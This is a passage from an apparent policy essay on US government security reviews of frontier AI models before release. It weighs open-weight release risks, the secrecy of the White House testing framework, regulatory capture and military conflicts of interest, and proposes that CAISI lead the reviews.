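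Review before release matters most for an open-weight model, because it is the last chance to stop the release. A company that finds a problem with a model on its own servers can add a classifier the next day. But the American AI Security Act would be hard to enforce against a developer in China, and a model published there is available everywhere within hours. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from federal devices. That might protect government data, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from downloading one, so preventing misuse would still depend heavily on defences such as DNA screening.

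### Closer ties and what they could cost

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews. This is convincing for nuclear weapons, where the necessary information is secret, and for attacks by foreign governments, where intelligence matters most. The argument is weaker for misuse by beginners using a chatbot, because Active Site ran its laboratory trial without the NSA's help.

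Developers have mixed feelings about government testing, but some have found it useful. Altman called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra under the June order "productive". That is encouraging, although a company has reason to praise a reviewer that could cause it trouble.

Many critics object to the secrecy. CBS News reported in September that the White House had finalised its testing framework by early August but hadn't published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to make the framework public. If a model passes a secret test, outsiders can't tell whether the test was demanding or whether it covered biology.

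Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. Its columnist agrees that secret approval doesn't inspire confidence, but thinks the process is mainly useful for giving the government an early view of what is coming, including cyber capabilities it would want to keep private. That justifies keeping the tests and detailed results secret, but not the rules. The government could publish which companies took part, how long each review lasted, which types of weapon it covered and whether the developer accepted the recommendations, without helping an attacker.

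Another worry is capture, meaning that officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. CAISI is at risk because it depends on the companies for access and may hire from the same small group of experts. The June order also lets developers and the government jointly choose which trusted partners get a model early, and that early access could become a valuable favour. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

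Companies' defenders can point out that, according to Politico's sources, the government's vetting would focus on the most advanced American models, so the burden would fall on the largest developers and spare their smaller rivals. This addresses Ferguson's concern better than it does the problem of friendly testers. Compulsory access would help more with that problem, because an agency that doesn't need an invitation is freer to report bad results. Having a second tester, such as UK AISI, check some of the results would also help.

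The third concern is military control. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties in NSPM-11. The administration replies that the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and requires commanders to answer for how they use AI. These rules may limit abuse, but an agency that both looks for dangers in a model and wants to use it still has a conflict of interest. For example, an intelligence agency that finds a new way to break into computers may prefer to keep it secret.

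Weapons testing can also alarm other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, and a secret military project that measures how well AI can help make them could look from outside like a weapons programme. Biden's officials anticipated this in the 2024 memorandum, which asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake classified evaluations for the development of offensive capabilities.

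They also kept the AI Safety Institute out of decisions about which models the government should use for national security, leaving those decisions to the agencies that wanted the models. The American AI Security Act would instead give the main review to the NSA, which has far more experience with computers than with pathogens. Congress could keep compulsory review but put CAISI in charge of it, with the NSA responsible for cyber tests, the NNSA for nuclear ones, and biologists from health and defence agencies for the rest. Companies would then deal with a civilian office that doesn't want their models for its own operations, and people with relevant training would assess virology results.
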